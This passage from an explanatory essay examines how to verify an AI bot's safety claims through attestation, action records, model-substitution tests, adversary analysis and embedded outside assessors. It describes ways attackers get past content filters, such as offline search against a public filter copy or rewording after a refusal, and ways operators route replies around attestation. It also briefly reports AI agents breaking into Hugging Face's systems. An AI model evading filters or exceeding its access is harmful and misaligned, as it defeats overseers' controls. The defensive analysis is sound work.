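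Jin and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Chantasantitam and colleagues that attests properties of large generative models. They present their own approach, proof-of-guardrail, as a more flexible alternative to attested audits. A new version of an audited model needs a new audit, but a developer using proof-of-guardrail can change the agent at any time without affecting the proof.

The invented bot could use the two methods together. An attested audit could show that the exact filter in `safety.yml` caught a certain share of a test set, and an attested reply could show that the same filter screened the reply. The audit could also use the project's secret held-out messages, and outsiders would still know that the score was genuine and that nobody had swapped the test set.

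### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a much larger scale. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original 2024 description, explains that the company records the measurement of every production release in a transparency log. Before sending a request, the device checks that the server's attested measurement matches a release in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. Apple's users don't have to do anything, whereas users of proof-of-guardrail have to verify each reply afterwards.

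Apple committed to publishing the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it. A device may therefore use a release before outsiders can examine it, though Apple can't remove that release from the log unnoticed. Researchers receive the compiled software but source code for only some security-critical parts, so inspecting PCC takes more skill than reading the bot's repository. Apple also provides tools for running the software on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company pays people who find problems with its security or privacy claims.

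In the original system, Apple makes the chips, writes the software and operates the servers. Anyone who uses attestation to check how Apple operates the servers therefore has to trust Apple as the hardware maker. Outside organisations reduce this problem a little. An observer unaffiliated with Apple monitors the inspection of new servers, and Apple (2026) has published a report, with Ernst & Young as auditor, on its controls over PCC's provisioning system in the year to April 2026.

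Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a newer version of PCC that runs outside Apple's own data centres, on Google's servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors, so in this respect the new version requires less trust in any single company than the original. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware it uses.

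MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that the system was not fully implemented at the announcement on 8 June 2026, and Apple planned to add the remaining protections during the summer preview. By 6 July, some features were using Google's servers, and *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported a new notice to users. Apple promised an updated security guide and details of a research programme later in the year. A verifier should check that guide for confirmation that every protection is active before treating the two versions as equivalent.

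PCC is good evidence that attestation can work for a very large number of users, though Apple's claims for it concern privacy. Attestation lets a device check which software a PCC server will use to process a request, but not whether the answer will be accurate or harmless.

### Attesting actions

The bot also opens pull requests, which a hash of a reply doesn't cover. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) examines what a record of an agent's action has to contain. The same action can take many forms. For example, `git push origin main` and `bash -c "git push origin main"` both publish code to the same branch, but a rule that looks for the exact text of the first command will miss the second. An agent may also carry out a slightly different action from the one a person approved.

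CAVA translates each action a into a standard description C(a), which includes the tool, the operation, its target, the systems it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. The action's fingerprint is a hash of selected fields in a fixed order:

F(a) = Hash(canon(C(a))).

Approvals and records refer to this fingerprint, not to the original command. In a related design, an approval also applies only to a particular policy version, agent, session and period, and lapses if any of these changes.

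Wang tested CAVA on 384 variants of 96 scenarios, and it scored 100% on all nine measures. Matching the raw text scored zero on seven of them. The result is weak evidence, because Wang built the benchmark and the paper promotes a commercial product based on CAVA. Some scores also rest on few cases, such as the twelve that test whether CAVA recognises the same action in different forms. Wang says the scores are evidence only about this collection of cases, and warns that the translation may fail for unfamiliar tools.

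The fields still make a useful starting point for the bot. A record of one pull request might look like this invented example:

```
operation:   create pull request
repository:  example/issue-bot
branch:      fix-1182
content:     sha256 5b0e…91aa
trigger:     issue 1182
run:         20417, request 2 of at most 3
policy:      safety.yml at commit 7d3f…a25c
control:     checked before the action, could block it
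result:      created pull request 1190
```

The `content` line is not among the standard fields that Wang lists, but the bot needs it because an approval for a harmless change to a branch would otherwise also fit a harmful change to the same branch. The `policy` line records which limit applied at the time. The `control` line discloses whether the software could have stopped the action or only observed it, as Wang advises. If the bot's TEE signed each record, a verifier could check claim 2 for a run by comparing the run's records with the pull requests on GitHub.

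The signature would show that nobody had altered the record, but not that the pull request was a good idea. Wang makes the same point about CAVA, whose signed records can accurately describe bad decisions.

### Testing a service without attestation

Few services offer attestation, so a verifier often has only a service's answers to examine. Several methods use these answers to test whether the service runs the model it advertises. The provider may have an incentive to use a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a quantised copy.

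Cai and colleagues tested the main methods in 2025 and found that most are easy to defeat:

- Asking the model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction can change the answer.
- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could not tell a quantised copy from the original. Their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.
- Benchmark scores barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.
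- A statistical comparison of many answers detected some full substitutions. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would do so for an honest provider.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each word was, gave a stronger signal. But the verifier needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and many providers reveal few or none of these figures. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was reliable against a determined provider, and they considered TEEs the most robust solution.

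A newer method is much cheaper and works on current models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are services like OpenRouter that pass requests on to other companies' models. The researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have different preferences, so how often a model picks each option forms a kind of fingerprint.

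Suppose the genuine model picked A 700 times and B 300 times in 1,000 trials, and the relay's model picked A 20 times and B 30 times in 50. If both came from one model, its best estimate would be 68.6% for A, so the relay should have picked A about 34 times. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures the difference between the observed and expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

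Here it is about 19.9, a value that chance would produce less than once in 50,000 tests. Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results, giving the most weight to the questions with the clearest differences.

They tried this on every pairing of 16 models, with one model passed off as another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. A test of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. A reference fingerprint, which the tester can reuse, took 5,000 requests and cost at most 96 cents.

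The method has several limits:

- The tester needs trusted access to the genuine model.
- The experiment compared different models. It did not include quantised copies of the same model, which Cai and colleagues had found the hardest to detect.
- A relay that recognises the test questions can still send them to the genuine model.
- The method can estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, but Miao and colleagues tested this only in simulations with a constant share.
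- Changes in settings can look like a change of model. For GPT-6 Sol, every system prompt that introduced a persona, a long context or a preferred position in the list triggered an alarm, although the model was the same.

The last limit matters most for the invented bot, because the bot always has a system prompt. An outsider would have to create the reference with the bot's published prompt and settings, then file 250 issues asking the bot to pick a colour. The maintainers can much more easily run the test on the service that hosts their filter or the bot's model, and publish the results. At a 5% significance level, a weekly test would give two or three false alarms a year, so they should repeat any failed test before accusing the provider.

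None of these methods shows whether the filter ran. To test that, a verifier can look for a harmless sentence that the published filter wrongly flags, then file an issue that leads the bot to quote it. If the sentence appears in a reply, and the filter reliably flags the whole reply when the verifier runs it, then either the published filter did not screen that reply or the bot posted it despite the flag. If the sentence never appears, the filter may have blocked it, or the bot may have used other words.

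### Checking claim 5 on the running server

The project can make the second half of claim 5 checkable by running the bot in a TEE. The project's task is easier than Jin and colleagues' because it has no private agent to protect. The maintainers can put the system prompt, `safety.yml`, the pull request counter and the call to the filter in the program that the TEE measures. They can publish the expected measurement with each release and make the build reproducible.

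The bot then automatically attaches an attestation document to every comment. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, the program can add up to 512 bytes of its own data to the document, enough for several hashes. The bot should include hashes of the issue, the reply and any settings it reads from outside the measured program. Adding the issue number prevents anyone from reusing the document for another issue with the same text. A verifier also has to check the date and compare the measurement with the current release, because a document from version 2.3 remains valid even after version 2.4 fixes a fault.

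This would detect most of the hidden changes described in the previous section. An environment variable that raised the limit would change the hash of the settings. If a feature flag in the settings turned the filter off for one issue in ten, the documents for those replies would show it.

The large model that writes the replies and the filter's model would both remain outside the measurement if other companies hosted them. For the large model, the project can only name the version it requested and publish the results of substitution tests. The filter's model, Llama Guard 3, is about the same size as the model Schnabl and colleagues ran in an enclave, so the maintainers could run it in one too, on a machine costing about $0.38 an hour. At the prototype's speed, screening a long reply might take a few minutes, which might be acceptable for a bot that answers bug reports.

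Attestation also cannot show that nothing else uses the bot's account. The maintainers issue its access token, so they can issue another and post comments or open pull requests from an ordinary computer. Those would lack a valid document. Anyone can write a script that lists the account's public comments and pull requests and marks the ones without one. The project therefore needs to word the claim so that it covers only attested output:

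"If a reply carries a valid attestation for version 2.4, then version 2.4 of the published code produced it with the listed settings. A reply without a valid attestation is unverified."

A verifier could refute this by finding a reply that has a valid document but could not have come from the published code. If the project can't afford about $140 a month for the enclave, it can still publish everything else, with the note suggested earlier that readers have only the maintainers' word for what is running.

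## What the evidence is worth against an adversary

Most of the checks described so far look for honest mistakes, such as a counter that resets or a settings file that has gone out of date. An adversary looks for the cases that the checks leave out, or controls what the checks can see. The invented bot's project has three kinds of adversary to consider:

- An outsider reads everything the project has published and can file issues, but can't change the code or the settings.
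- A dishonest operator runs the server, decides what to publish, and wants users to believe a claim that is false.
- An intruder has taken over a maintainer's account or put harmful code into a dependency, a component that the project gets from someone else. The maintainers are honest and don't know.

Evidence that is strong against one of them can be nearly worthless against another.

| Evidence | Outsider | Dishonest operator | Intruder |
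|---|---|---|---|
| Published configuration | Holds for enforced controls, because reading a limit doesn't remove it. It also shows attackers any mistake. | Shows only what the operator chose to publish. | Holds only if someone notices the harmful change. |
| Tests of fixed rules | Hold for the cases they cover. | Anyone can rerun them on the published code, but the server may run different code. | Weak. The intruder can edit the tests or write code that behaves well during them. |
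| Error rates | Weak. The attacker chooses the inputs. | Weak. The operator chooses the test set and can publish the best of many results. | Weak. A fault with a rare trigger won't show up in an average. |
| Provenance | Holds, but someone who only sends messages never touches the release. | Links a package to its source without showing that the server runs it. | Catches files added outside the normal release process, but not harmful code that went through it. |
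| Attestation | Holds, but a harmful reply that got past the guardrail also carries a valid proof. | The best evidence available, for replies that carry it. | Accurately identifies the compromised code. |

### The dispute over openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Many people have to know a design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is easier to keep secret and quicker to change because it is short and few people need it.

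Supporters of openness also argue that publishing a project brings in people who help defend it. When GitLab joined its industry alliance in October 2026, it argued that AI security is strongest when a broad community can inspect, test and improve it. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a 2024 meeting of 45 researchers, engineers and policy leaders that reached a similar view. Both are statements of principle, without data on how many flaws outside readers find. Part of the xz backdoor was in a public repository, but Freund found the backdoor because logins were slow. A small project may have no outside readers helping to defend it, and an attack requires only one hostile reader.

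The main argument against openness is that publication can't be undone. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said it had offered GPT-3 only through an API partly because nobody can adjust access to a released model that turns out to have harmful uses. Weedon makes the same point about OpenAI's later open models. Both discuss models that people could misuse directly. An attacker can't do harm with a content filter itself, but can practise evading it on a copy that the project can't take back.

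### How far Kerckhoffs's principle carries over

The bot's enforced controls fit the principle well. An attacker who has read the counter's code knows the limit is three, but the server still refuses a fourth pull request. The control depends on a few secrets, such as the access token and the maintainers' passwords. If one leaks, the maintainers can replace it in minutes without rewriting anything. Checking replies against a stored list of keys also fits, as long as the project publishes the code but not the list.

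Publication carries a risk even here, because it shows a flaw to everyone at once. An attacker who found the crash fault in the counter before the maintainers did could have used it repeatedly. Once the maintainers fix the fault, knowing about it no longer helps an attacker.

A learned filter has no small secret of this kind. Llama Guard 3 contains about eight billion numbers, and its verdict depends on all of them together. The maintainers of a private filter could treat the whole file as the key, but they couldn't easily change it, and a filter retrained on similar examples would probably repeat many of the same mistakes. The threshold would be a weak key, even though an operator can change it in seconds. If it can take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, there are only about a hundred settings, and a message that scores near zero passes at almost all of them.

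A key also has to match exactly, while many different messages can get past a filter. At a recall of 54%, the filter missed 46 of every 100 harmful test items, even though none had been written to evade it. An attacker with a public copy of the filter can try thousands of versions of a message offline and send the bot only one that works. The project's log would then show a single issue and none of the failed attempts that might have warned the maintainers.

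Publishing the filter therefore helps an attacker in a way that publishing the counter doesn't. Secrecy would give the invented project limited protection, because Llama Guard 3 is already public and the maintainers could hide only that they use it. A project with its own private filter can keep it secret and use an attested audit to prove the filter's score, but then outsiders can't look for gaps that the audit missed.

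For learned filters, the principle works better as design advice. Maintainers should assume that an attacker has a copy of the filter and not rely on it as the only barrier between a hostile message and serious harm.

### What Mozilla publishes and what it holds back

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has chosen a middle course for its attack tests. Its AI security team, 0DIN, pays researchers bounties for finding new ways to manipulate AI systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the release of a scanner that sends prepared attacks, called probes, to an AI system and reports how many succeed. The public version includes 179 probes covering 35 families of vulnerability, and six more from the bounty programme.

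Organisations that use a managed edition get nearly 500 probes for techniques that are not yet public. If none of these are also in the public library, a little over a quarter of all the probes are public. Mozilla says it will add more to the public library as it discloses techniques, so it intends at least some of the secrecy to be temporary. It argues that keeping its tools to itself would make 0DIN slightly stronger and leave the wider internet weaker.

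The arrangement resembles software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. It works less well for AI models because a model trained to resist one published attack may still be vulnerable to a variation, whereas a correct fix removes a software bug. The withheld probes can also serve as a held-out test set. But Mozilla also has a commercial reason to withhold them, and projects that use only the free scanner are warned later.

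The invented project could run the 185 public probes and publish the results with the scanner's version. Good results would show that the bot resists these known techniques, but they would be much weaker evidence that it resists an attacker who can choose others.

### Average error rates and chosen inputs

Suppose a filter catches every harmful message except those containing one rare word. Testers draw 10,000 harmful messages at random. None contains the word, so they correctly report that the filter caught them all. An attacker who discovers the word can get any harmful message past the filter by including it.

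In symbols, let D(x) be the probability that the test includes message x, and m(x) the probability that the filter misses it. The test estimates the average

Σ D(x)·m(x),

but an attacker looks for the x with the largest m(x). That value can be 1 even if the average is close to 0, so the average sets no limit on how well a chosen message will do.

Attackers can also succeed through persistence alone. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

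1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts.

A clean test is also weaker evidence against an attacker who keeps trying. The 300 clean conversations in the earlier leak test supported an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate per conversation. If the rate were that high, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the key. To keep that chance below 5%, the leak rate would have to be below about 0.05%, and it would take about 5,800 clean conversations to support that bound. Those conversations would also have to resemble the attacker's, which is hard to arrange.

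Real attempts are rarely independent, which can raise or lower an attacker's chance of success. A filter that always misses one of 100 attack techniques and always stops the other 99 has an average failure rate of 1% across the techniques. Someone who picks a technique at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries each technique once is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from refusals, as when Noma's researchers reworded their GitLost request after the model had refused it. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but it is not an upper limit.

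An adversary gains nothing by repeating an attempt against a fixed rule that is correct and covers every route. For example, the counter blocks the fourth pull request however many times the adversary tries.

### A dishonest operator

An outsider has to defeat the guardrails, but a dishonest operator can leave them working and arrange for the evidence to mislead.

An operator can get around attestation by sending some replies through an unguarded route. Suppose the operator attests 95 of the bot's 100 replies and leaves out the five that recommend a sponsor's product. Each proof is valid, and the operator can truthfully say that 95% of the bot's replies carry one. Because the bot answers in public, a verifier can list its replies and examine the five without a proof. On a private chat service, outsiders can't count the replies. The attested program could number its replies so that a gap would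 reveal any the operator held back, but a reply from an ordinary computer would never receive a number, so it would leave no gap.

Selective demonstrations are harder to detect. If a bot gives a bad answer to 30% of difficult questions, a set of ten questions will produce no bad answers about 3% of the time. The operator can repeat the demonstration, perhaps 35 times, until a set has no bad answers, and publish only that recording. A signature would prove that the recording is genuine but would not reveal the discarded attempts.

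Outside reviews have the same weakness if the operator chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a reviewer approves sound safeguards 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. One approval multiplies the odds that the safeguards are sound by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the operator commissions five independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one, unsound safeguards will get at least one approval 83% of the time. The published approval now multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Readers can guard against this only if the operator announces each test or review before it starts.

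Even an honest company may keep control over what a reviewer publishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to become dangerous. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but disclosed that the review was deliberately narrow and that a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the text. The absence of a serious criticism is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a review that needed no approval, although nothing here shows that OpenAI removed anything important.

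The operator can also choose a guardrail because it misses the relevant harm. A bot that gives users biased advice about what to buy could pass nearly all its replies through Llama Guard 3, which wasn't built to look for such advice. Claim 4 would be true and the attestation valid. A negligent operator who picked an unsuitable filter would produce the same evidence. Either way, a verifier can ask which harms the filter was built for and how it performed on them. Even a suitable guardrail may not be enough if the operator finds ways past it, as in Jin and colleagues' example of a financial news agent that offers false advice.

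### An intruder in the project

A compromised dependency runs inside the bot's own program with the same permissions, so harmful code in a library on the bot's server can ignore the counter, take the access token and open fifty pull requests. The published counter is still correct, and its tests still pass. Provenance checks may also pass if the library was in the build from the start.

Controls outside the program can still work. If GitHub requires a maintainer's approval before anything reaches the main branch, and the token can't change that rule, the harmful library can open pull requests but can't merge them. But an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to change the rule.

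Copies that other people hold are harder for an intruder to alter. A verifier who saved version 2.4, its tests and its hashes can compare them with the current release, and entries in a transparency log remain even if the intruder rewrites the project's front page. The comparison helps only if the saved version was clean, and someone still has to recognise the harmful change among the harmless ones.

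Attestation does not stop an intruder whose code is in the measured program. It helps once somebody discovers the attack, because each attestation document identifies the version that produced the reply. The maintainers can then list the attested replies from the compromised version and warn the people who received them.

### Limiting what an attack can achieve

The simplest response is to claim less. The project could put the filter's measured error rates beside claim 4 and add that a determined attacker will probably get past the filter more often than the test items did. Nobody could then fairly read the claim as a promise of safety. But a narrower claim does not protect anyone by itself, and a dishonest operator can word a claim narrowly to avoid an inconvenient subject.

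Layered controls reduce the harm if the layers fail for different reasons. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same messages, together they still miss 10%. Maintainers can measure how much the second filter helps by running both on the same harmful messages and counting those that pass both. Even a low count doesn't show that the filters will stop an attacker, because an attacker with copies of both can search for a message that passes them.

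Combining different kinds of control usually helps more. If a hostile message gets past the bot's filter, the bot still can't reveal a private repository that its token doesn't cover. But it can give harmful advice in a comment it is allowed to post, and no token setting prevents that.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of five issues a day gives an attacker about a 5% chance each day. Over thirty days the chance rises to 78%, and an attacker with twenty accounts can make 100 attempts on the first day. A limit mainly gives the maintainers time to notice an attack, so it helps little if nobody reads the alerts. It also doesn't stop an attacker from practising on a copy of the filter.

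Held-out tests guard against tuning, but attackers don't draw their messages from the held-out set. People who try to break the system provide evidence closer to the real threat. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in its open models. Weedon welcomed the contest but noted that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had addressed them. If the invented project runs a smaller contest, it should publish how many people took part, how long they spent, what access they had and which findings it excluded, because a lack of successful attacks is weak evidence if only three people tried for an afternoon.

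### Outside assessors inside the company

None of these measures lets an outsider see what a dishonest operator keeps private. Someone independent needs inside access to check that. OpenAI came under pressure to allow such access after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo tests models for hidden objectives and stood to gain from the access it recommended, but the argument resembles the fourth question about the bot, since a test of one version shows little about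 what else is running.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, on terms that vary a good deal.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
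| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Models saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. |
| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and researchers |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Access to internal models and systems. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

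ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may get access to resources including source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. That is far more than anyone could learn from a public repository. The agreements could therefore produce evidence about training and internal use that tests of a public model can't provide.

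OpenAI still keeps considerable control. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", but it is a statement by the company and involves no protected hardware.

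That last right may be the most useful term for readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. A report is much harder to pass off as a general approval if it identifies the questions the evaluators couldn't answer.

Critics think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi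 raises an objection more relevant to safety claims, which is that none of the four assessments sets out to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers themselves had reported this limitation.

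By early December the two sides were disputing the access in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report of a complaint by Alex Meinke of Apollo that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would still show that the access OpenAI gave did not support the claims under assessment.

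The invented project can arrange something similar with few resources. It can invite a maintainer from an unrelated project to inspect the server on a day the visitor chooses, read any log, and publish a report. The project may remove only passwords and users' private data from that report. The visitor could confirm that the server runs version 2.4 and look for a second access token. The project's own maintainers could still change the server the next morning, so they would need to allow unannounced repeat inspections or combine the inspection with attestation.
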